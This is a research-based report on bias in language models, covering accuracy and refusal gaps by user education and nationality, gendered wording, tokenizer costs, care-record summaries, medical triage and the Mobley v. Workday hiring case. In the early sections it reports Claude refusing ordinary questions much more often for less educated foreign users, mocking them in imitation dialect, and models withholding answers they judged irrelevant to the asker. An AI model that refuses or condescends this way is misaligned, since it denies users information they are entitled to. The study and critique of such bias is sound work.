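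Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that all three models underperform for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The study's other user biographies give this some support. GPT-4 scored 2 to 3 points lower on science for six other less educated users, whatever their country, and all three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers. But the non-native speakers also came from other countries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their English from that of their nationality. Some of the smaller gaps may be chance, since the study uses a lenient 10 percent significance level.

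Country alone mattered less. When the user biographies were adapted from those of real PhD students, Claude's science score was 3 to 4 points lower for Iranian users and about normal for American and Chinese users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country.

Only Claude refused one group much more than the others. It declined to choose an answer 10.9 percent of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography and 3.0 percent for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2 percent of questions in any group, and Llama 3 at most 2 percent. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude refused some questions about nuclear power, drugs, the September 11 attacks and anatomy, including one about which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs.

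Refusals could account for more than half of Claude's drop in accuracy for less educated foreign users. Across the five biographies of such users with published scores, Claude averaged about 11 points below its score without a biography, and it refused such users about 7 points more often. The comparison is rough because the refusal figure seems to include at least one more biography.

The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44 percent of those Claude gave to less educated users. The figure was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. Claude refused about a tenth of the questions from the worst-affected group, so perhaps one in twenty of all its replies to them was condescending.

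Claude wrote some of the mocking replies in imitation dialect, such as "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". In others it wrote as if it lived in the user's village. It may have been continuing the biography in the user's voice instead of answering him, but he would still receive a parody of his own speech.

### What has happened since 2024

All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put one-line descriptions of the asker before factual questions. It tested six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, but compared reading levels only on three Claude models.

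Claude 3 Sonnet answered 41 percent of biomedical research questions correctly for advanced readers and 31 percent for beginners. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52 and 51 percent. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the newer model still did better for advanced readers (54 percent) than for beginners (49 percent). The gap seems to have shrunk within one model family, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current systems.

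### Why the asker changes the answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human ratings in post-training may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on their ratings could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. None of the studies here tested this, for example by training copies of a model on ratings from experts and from non-experts. The explanation accounts for wrong answers better than refusals, and it doesn't by itself explain why Claude treated less educated Iranians so much worse than less educated Americans.

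Excessive caution better explains the refusals. Post-training may discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead or harm. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question for others.

Akpinar and colleagues looked for such reasons in 2,000 cases where an unrelated description of the asker had changed whether the answer was correct. They sorted the replies with help from a language model, and a reply could fall into several categories. In 868 cases the model claimed not to know something. In 229 it withheld information because of what it inferred about the asker's intent, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. For example, one model wouldn't tell an orthodontist which river flows through a gorge in Europe.

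Orthodontists are not a vulnerable group, so some of these failures happen because chatbots treat a description of the user as a limit on what the user may ask. This could also have affected the 2024 results, since a science exam is more relevant to a neuroscientist than to a village fisherman. It is less likely to explain the gap between the less educated Iranian and the less educated American, since neither had a scientific background.

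In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but less often when the request was in African American English. This suggests that naming an identity can make models more cautious.

Telling a model to answer objectively can prevent some of this. Akpinar and colleagues found that an unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on short factual questions by 22 percent, but by only 0.3 percent when they added this instruction. The older Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy still fell by 58 percent with the instruction.

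The third candidate, the user's writing style, has been tested most directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests for writing help from Chinese into English, each at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models and had another model score the replies out of five. The models rarely repeated spelling or grammar mistakes from the requests, but they tended to copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary.

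A one-point increase in one aspect of a request's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's quality, compared with 0.21 points for making the model ten times larger. Content, meaning how well the request developed its ideas, was among the aspects that mattered most, and a vague request is harder for anyone to answer well. So probably only part of the gap is a penalty for sounding foreign.

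*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in Chicano, Appalachian and Southern English. The models got 5 to 17 percent of the reworded general-knowledge questions wrong, but no more than 2 percent of the SciQ questions. Because the models had answered every original question correctly, their scores could only fall, and any rewording would probably have caused some errors.

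### Wording associated with women

In the Johns Hopkins University study *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested subtler differences. They collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with and once without features that linguists have found more often in women's speech and writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". Human checkers judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites were requests for the same thing as the original.

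GPT-4, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B generally gave less formal replies with shorter words to the prompt versions associated with women, most clearly for emails and job applications. The study's abstract also describes the replies as shorter, but the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. Asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name had almost no effect, so an audit that swaps only names would miss this bias.

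The researchers argue that the models weren't simply mirroring the user's style. Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that mirroring accounted for a third or less. That figure is the share of the variation in the replies' complexity that the prompts' complexity could predict, not the share of the gap between the two versions that mirroring caused. If replies vary a lot for other reasons, mirroring could account for little of the total variation and still cause the whole gap.

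The rewriting may also have changed what the user seemed to want. In the study's example, "Let's compose an email together" got a chatty introduction before the draft, which would lower the formality score if the researchers measured the whole reply. The test prompts, which combined several features, were also more extreme than real users' requests. In a large collection of real requests, hedges appeared in 5 percent of sentences and tag questions such as "isn't it?" in less than 1 percent.

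A plainer email isn't necessarily worse, and the study didn't ask recipients what they thought. In a small additional test, an AI judge usually rated the replies to the male-associated versions as more authoritative and competent. Van Koevering and Field recommend training models to write for a document's audience instead of matching the request. The models already did this with politeness. The prompts associated with women were far more polite, but the replies did not differ in politeness.

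### One sentence in five languages

Some users get less for their money because of how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers fit the tokenizer to sample text before pretraining, usually with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token until the vocabulary is full.

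If most of the sample is English, "t" and "h" merge into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the", and common words become single tokens. A letter in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes three bytes. If the sample contains little Odia, many of those bytes never merge, and an Odia word can take a dozen tokens or more.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into languages of India. The average English sentence took 26.09 tokens on the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The Odia translations took 5.01 times as many, so the same sentence comes to:

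26.09 × 5.01 ≈ 131 tokens

At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million tokens written, a million such sentences cost about $261 in English and $1,307 in Odia. The extra tokens also fill up the context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 4,900 English sentences or 980 Odia ones.

| Language | Tokens per sentence | Cost of writing a million sentences | Sentences in a 128,000-token window |
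|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | $261 | 4,906 |
| Hindi | 41 | $410 | 3,125 |
| Bengali | 45 | $449 | 2,852 |
| Odia | 131 | $1,307 | 979 |
| Santali | 358 | $3,580 | 358 |

A model writes one token at a time, so the reply in Odia also takes about five times as long. Chatbot subscribers don't pay per token, but they still wait longer, and the chatbot can keep less of the conversation in memory. A company that pays per token may decide not to offer Odia.

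The gap in token counts has narrowed for many languages. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, a Gujarati greeting falls from 145 tokens to 33 with the new tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in a set of sentences and found that Hindi fell from 4.8 times the English count to 1.6 times, but Santali rose from 12.8 times to 13.7. Recent models from the Indian company Sarvam use only 1.8 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, and 1.4 times as many for Odia. High counts therefore aren't inevitable for these scripts, because token counts depend heavily on which languages a developer fits the tokenizer to.

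African languages have similar problems. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 7.4 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, while Google's Gemma 4 uses 2.5 times as many. Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost, but this probably overstates the cost of Amharic, because Amharic words carry more meaning and a text needs fewer of them. If an Amharic translation had three-quarters as many words as the English original, it would cost about 5.5 times as much as the original on GPT-5.

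### Accuracy in languages with less text

Answers also tend to be less accurate in languages with little training text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher error rates in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a benchmark of everyday knowledge on which models did very well on questions about the United States and far worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. These questions differ in both culture and language, so part of the gap may come from models being less accurate about Ethiopia in any language.

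*Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by asking several models 54 questions about school-level facts in different languages and having bilingual people check the answers. The models answered less truthfully outside English, and did worse in rarer languages. Each question counts for almost 2 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. None of this work measures the gap in the leading models of late 2026.

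Tokenizers may contribute to the errors. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. But languages that need many tokens per word usually also have little training text, and either could be the cause. Arimbur and colleagues cite other work showing that using fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a model better.

### Adapting to users without excluding them

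Some differences in replies are appropriate. A twelve-year-old and a doctor who ask about diabetes need different explanations, and someone still learning English may welcome short sentences. Models can also adapt too little. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) found that models replying to people who mix languages barely adjusted to how well each person knew the second language.

But adapting to the user often doesn't help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred replies that drew on stored information about the user in 39 percent of comparisons and replies without it in 42 percent. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a user profile changed performance on emotional reasoning in 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used small models as learners. Those taught by a personalised model ended up about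 10 percent less accurate, though real learners might notice mistakes that a small model accepts.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a sensible dividing line, which is that the wording and complexity of an answer may vary with the user but the facts should not. An auditor could turn this into a paired test:

1. Write down the facts, warnings and options that a good answer to the question must contain.
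2. Ask the question many times, changing only the cue about the user.
3. Have someone who can't see the cue check each reply against the list.

The model has adapted if both users get everything on the list and only the vocabulary, length or examples differ. It has excluded a user who more often gets an error, a refusal or an incomplete answer, unless the cue changes the correct answer.

In tests by Akpinar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave beginners simpler language and more examples on trivia questions. Its accuracy on these questions was 92.5 percent for beginners, compared with 92.8 percent when it had no description of the user. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 6 percentage points lower for beginners than with no description.

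*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers about medical problems and government benefits based on the identity that a user's writing suggested. Where a person lives can determine whether they qualify for a benefit, so a different answer may be right. But a model that infers where someone lives from their writing style may guess wrong, so asking would be better.

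The test doesn't work as well for the Johns Hopkins emails, which have no fixed list of facts. For these, an auditor could ask recipients which email they would take more seriously, without telling them how the sender had worded the request. The test also doesn't cover tone. Claude gave Alexei the correct fact, but in a mock Russian accent ("Bar graph is right answer").

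## Summaries of care records that understate women's needs

Care records can span decades, and services in the UK and the US already use language models to summarise them. An older woman may never see the summary her social worker relies on. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that Google's Gemma model described the same needs more mildly when the person was a woman.

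### One record, two genders

The London School of Economics (LSE), where Rickman works, calls the study the first to measure gender bias in model-written notes based on real care records (*AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, 2025). The records came from a London council and dated from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used "pen portraits" of 200 to 500 words, in which social workers describe an older person's needs at the time of an assessment.

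Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each portrait and then wrote a second version with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in length after excluding words such as "man" and "woman". That left 617 pairs for a paired test.

Four models summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, are older models from 2019. Each model worked with six settings for maximum length, which gives:

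617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

The first measure was sentiment, or how positive or negative a text sounds. Rickman tried three automatic scorers on the original pairs and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender, which would have looked like bias in the summaries. The other two scorers' results were barely correlated (0.09), but both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. That can be a disadvantage in a care record, because a text sounds more positive when it mentions fewer problems.

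Rickman then counted words related to four themes. The two versions of each record contained these words equally often, so a consistent difference between their summaries must come from the model.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
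| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health words and 8 percent more mental health words for men than for women. The physical health gap amounts to one extra word in every five or six summaries, so most individual summaries would look normal. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any theme.

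The differences are clearer in counts of single words. Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "despite" more often for women, usually to say that a woman was coping despite her impairments. Gemma also tended to open a woman's summary by saying that the text described her needs, whereas it opened the man's by stating his needs directly.

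These gaps come mainly from details that Gemma left out for women, rather than from illnesses it invented for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records and found only 18 invented ones, 11 of them about women.

The tests on the themes probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat words from six summaries of the same record as independent. But Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 invented case notes, with a gap for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

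### From wording to care

In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of a woman with the same record, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both descriptions could be true of the same person, but a social worker with a long waiting list would probably visit the man first and might decide that the woman didn't need a visit.

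This leads to allocative harm only if the model writes a summary that is milder than the record, a social worker reads it and gets a milder impression of the person's needs, that impression lowers the assessment of need, and the council then provides less care. Rickman tested only the first step. No social worker read the summaries as part of the study, and nobody's care depended on them.

The second step is plausible, since people in the hiring experiments described earlier largely followed biased advice. But those participants were given recommendations rather than summaries, and they lacked social workers' training. Rickman supports this step partly with a study of how the display of records affects errors in intensive care, a different setting from home care.

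The third step is the most doubtful, because a social worker normally meets the person before deciding what they need. Rickman accepts that a visit should correct some first impressions but thinks it would be optimistic to expect visits to correct them all. If the milder wording misled social workers about 10 women in every 100, and visits corrected 8 of those impressions, the other 2 women would still get too little care, or get it late. Nobody has measured either number. Researchers could measure the first by giving social workers one summary from each pair and asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care it needs.

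The last step is the safest assumption, since councils allocate care according to assessed need.

### Emergency patients with social labels

Other researchers have asked models for medical decisions instead of summaries. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Mahmud Omar and others at the New York medical school. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Each case's clinical details stayed the same while labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused" (homeless) changed.

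*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and smaller version of the study. It lists the four questions the models had to answer about each case: whether it was urgent, which tests the patient needed, whether to admit them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment. Each case also had a control version with no social label.

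In the published study, the models suggested advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often suggested no further testing for low-income patients. The largest differences were in mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at about six to seven times the comparison rate.

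Differences in urgency were much smaller. In the 2024 version, being Black, unhoused, Indigenous or transgender raised the urgency score by less than 2 points out of 100. This bias is also the opposite of the one in Gemma's summaries, since these patients got more attention. More attention can still harm patients if it means an unnecessary invasive procedure, or a psychiatric referral for someone who came in with a broken wrist.

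### Retests on newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in all 500 cases, which means it was responding to the label and not to the symptoms. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

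*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a product that OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. It found no significant effect of race or sex on how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. The product's advice was not urgent enough for 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients. But the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more, so the paper goes too far in describing the product as showing resistance to bias.

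*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is the largest recent test of the effect of gender. The researchers added invented first names to real emergency records from a Boston hospital and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in name and gender. Five models sorted the patients into the five levels of urgency that US emergency departments use. In a separate run, the researchers removed the name, age and gender.

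| Model | Pairs that got different levels | Same, with identity removed | Woman rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, but the third column of their results makes this doubtful for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. That column shows the differences that remain after the identity is removed from both versions of a record. The two versions should then be identical, so any remaining differences are noise. For these three models, there was as much disagreement between identical records as between a man's and a woman's.

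The last column is better evidence, because noise should lower the urgency rating equally often for men and women. DeepSeek gave the man and the woman different levels in 12.0 percent of pairs. The woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2 percent of pairs and the man in 3.8 percent, a net disadvantage for women in roughly 4 pairs out of 100. Gemini's net figure is under 2 out of 100. DeepSeek's gap was widest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

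The race and sex mentioned in a prompt also affect how newer commercial models interpret dental X-rays. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports effects in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though even the largest effect shifted answers by less than 6 percent of the distance between two neighbouring categories.

### When a difference is medically justified

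Doctors should sometimes treat groups differently, as with prostate screening. For any difference, it is reasonable to ask whether the group label gives a doctor relevant information that is missing from the rest of the record.

Income fails this test for scans because it doesn't change what a scan would find. Homelessness is harder to judge. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which covers children's emergency care, counts unstable housing as a non-clinical detail. That is sensible for deciding how soon a doctor should see someone, but a patient with pneumonia and nowhere to recover may have a good medical reason to stay in hospital. Some of the extra admissions that Omar and others found for unhoused patients could therefore be justified.

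The simplest way to avoid the problem is to leave out cases in which the trait matters. Rickman removed portraits that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, and Young and Matthews left 22 sex-specific cases, such as prostate complaints, out of their pairs. This keeps the remaining comparisons clean, but neither study tested the models on the cases it left out, which include some where a mistake about gender would matter most.

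A study can use an unlabelled control to tell whether a label changed the answer, but it needs an outside standard to tell which answer was right. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the published study compared the models with doctors' judgements as well as with the control. But doctors can share a bias, and Young and Matthews cite a registry of almost 600,000 heart attack patients in which women got less aggressive treatment than men of the same race. Written guidelines partly guard against this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had three doctors base their answers on them.

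Another check is to compare a model's output with real disease rates. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90 percent of the fictional heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men, although men make up about half of real patients. Accurate use of sex as medical evidence would not produce so large a gap.

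Hospital admissions are weak evidence that DeepSeek's lower urgency ratings for women were medically sound. Among patients it placed at the same level of urgency, the hospital had admitted women and men at nearly equal rates. But a shift affecting 4 women in 100 would barely change those rates, and the doctors who decided on admissions may also have underestimated women's needs.

Gemma's summaries are easier to judge than any of these recommendations, because the model had to report needs that a social worker had already recorded. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "health complications". There is no medical reason to leave out the diagnoses because the person is a woman.

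### Whether the bias was avoidable

Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year, are about the same size and summarised the same records, but only Gemma's summaries showed a gender gap. So a model can learn from human text without playing down women's needs in its summaries. Newer models aren't always better, though, because the gap was larger for Gemma than for either of the two models from 2019.

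*Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the contrast to choices made in training. That is broadly likely, but nobody has identified the choice, and Meta may have been lucky. The article also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones. Rickman's counts don't support this, since Gemma used more mental health words for men. BART was the model that used "emotional" more for women, 33 times compared with 6 for men.

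Bias varies by model and task, so a buyer has to test the model it intends to use on the kind of record it will summarise. A council can't solve the problem by choosing Llama 3 for everything, as Rickman cites other work in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when it summarised material from Wikipedia. BART's summaries of care records differed by gender, but *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), the source of one of Rickman's measures, found no significant gender bias in what BART or its other models selected from news articles. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* studied three Chinese models and also found that bias varied by model and task. One of the models suggested that women needed less pain medication.

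Rickman published the code for doing so. Google could not have used the London records, which are confidential. But the invented notes showed the same gap, so Google could have found the bias before release with a few hundred invented cases.

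## Mobley v. Workday and proving discrimination without intent

Rejected job applicants can't check a model for bias as a developer can, by giving it the same record under two names. They often don't know whether software scored their applications. Derek Mobley is trying to prove discrimination from that position. He and several other applicants accuse Workday, which sells recruitment software, of supplying tools that disadvantage people by race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies the accusation, and no court has decided whether it is true.

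### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. When he sued in February 2023, he said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs at employers he believed used Workday, according to TechTarget's *Lawsuit alleges Workdays AI enables hiring bias*. He later said the number was more than 100, and says every employer turned him down.

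The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the revised complaint that July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

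Lin thought Mobley's allegations were enough for his claim of unintentional discrimination to proceed. Mobley said he had applied for one job at 12:55 am and been rejected at 1:50 am, which suggested that no person had read the application. He said he was also rejected for a job with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. Lin compared his record to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him.

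The comparison is generous, because all 100 applications share one man's work history, and any weakness in it counts 100 times. A run of 100 straight rejections is also less surprising than it looks. If an applicant has a one-in-twenty chance of passing each screening, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, which is about 6,000 of every million people who send 100 applications. With a one-in-fifty chance of passing, it is 13 percent. Mobley's record is a good reason to examine the software, but it is weak evidence of discrimination.

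### The vendor as the employer's agent

The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

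Most software doesn't meet that test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision, and the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling its customers. The employers using the tool would have no intent to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley at this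 stage. Lin is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her rulings.

She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Mobley had argued that the company knew about its tools' effects, but the appeals court's precedents require intent to harm a group, not just knowledge that a policy will harm it. A company that learns of a bias and tolerates it may therefore escape liability for intentional discrimination. Mobley can revive the claim if he finds evidence of intent, but until then the case depends on disparate impact.

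### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Suppose an employer uses software to screen applicants for a call centre, and the software marks down résumés with gaps in employment. It advances 50 percent of the men (200 of 400) and 35 percent of the women (70 of 200).

A rejected woman who claims disparate treatment has to show that the employer or vendor treated her worse because she is a woman. She starts by showing that she was qualified and that either similar men did better or something else about the rejection suggests discrimination. The employer then has to give a lawful reason, such as her five-year gap, but doesn't have to prove that it was the real reason. She has to persuade the court that it wasn't. If the software treats men's gaps the same way, she will probably lose.

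The results of paired tests like those described earlier are hard to classify under this scheme. If changing only the name changes a model's answer, the model has responded to race or sex itself, which looks like disparate treatment. But a court would ask what the employer or vendor intended, and both may have been unaware that the model did this.

Disparate impact doesn't require intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company had required high school diplomas for jobs that people without diplomas did well. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination by race and sex, in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

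1. The applicant shows a significant gap between groups, identifies the practice responsible and shows that it caused the gap. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process for analysis, the applicant may challenge the whole process, which could matter for software that can't explain its scores.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The call centre might show that people with employment gaps tend to resolve fewer calls.
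3. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. A short simulated call might predict performance just as well and advance more women.

The third step could be a powerful way for applicants to challenge software, because a developer can often train several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. In the study of care records, Llama 3 and Gemma did the same job, and only Gemma's summaries showed a gender gap. But applicants would have to find an alternative and test it, ideally on data about the employer's own applicants, which they don't have unless a court orders the employer or vendor to provide it.

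Age claims are easier to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For the call centre:

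ratio = 35% / 50% = 0.70

The software fails because it advanced 70 women and would have needed to advance 80 to reach a ratio of 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, so the sample is big enough for the gap to be taken seriously.

Failing the rule doesn't prove that a practice is illegal, because the employer can still justify it. A practice that passes can still be illegal, because the guidelines let smaller gaps count if they are statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also discount larger gaps from very small samples. If only five women had applied and one had advanced, the ratio would be 0.4, but one more success would have raised it to 0.8.

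Whether an employer passes the rule also depends heavily on how selective it is. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 92 percent of candidates with white-sounding names and 90 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The ratio of 0.98 easily passes, although the gap was far too consistent to be chance. A stricter screener that advanced 8 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other would have almost the same gap in percentage points, but it would fail with a ratio of 0.75.

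The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, though the same calculation can measure an age gap. The law also protects men and white people, so employers could face claims for using the newer chat models that preferred women and Black candidates.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

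Workday objected that employers choose whether to use its AI, that its effects could vary between employers and that some applicants weren't qualified. Lin replied that the court can decide for everyone at once whether the system disadvantages older people. Someone who wants the court to stop a discriminatory practice only has to show that it made her compete on unequal terms and that she intends to apply again. She doesn't have to show that she would have got the job, though her qualifications could affect any claim for money.

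Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in this period, so the invitation could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The 1.1 billion includes rejections in which AI played no part. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Lin added applicants whom HiredScore had screened, although Workday bought that product after the suit began.

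The invitation had little bearing on the merits because the standard at this stage is lenient. Workday called the decision a procedural ruling that "relies on allegations, not evidence" (quoted by People of Color in Tech, 2026).

Lin's most important ruling in March 2026 was that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. Workday had noted that Congress considered an amendment to cover applicants and never passed it. It also cited two federal appeals courts that had ruled against applicants, as HR Dive (2026) reports, but Lin was not persuaded. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer, sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". That is true of the case so far, but an appeals court that disagreed with Lin could end the federal age claim without hearing any evidence about the software. In July, Lin refused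 to let Workday appeal the point early because the appeal would not have brought the case closer to its end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

Lin's March order also dismissed the claims under California law and the disability claim of a plaintiff who had survived cancer and has asthma, but she allowed revisions, and these claims survived in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California's law can apply to people outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. The revised disability claim alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin struck out an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked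 permission to add it.

*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs were asking for class-action status by September. A class action can cover people who never signed up, whereas the age collective includes only those who joined, now more than 15,000. On 10 November, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she broke up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

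### Workday's answer

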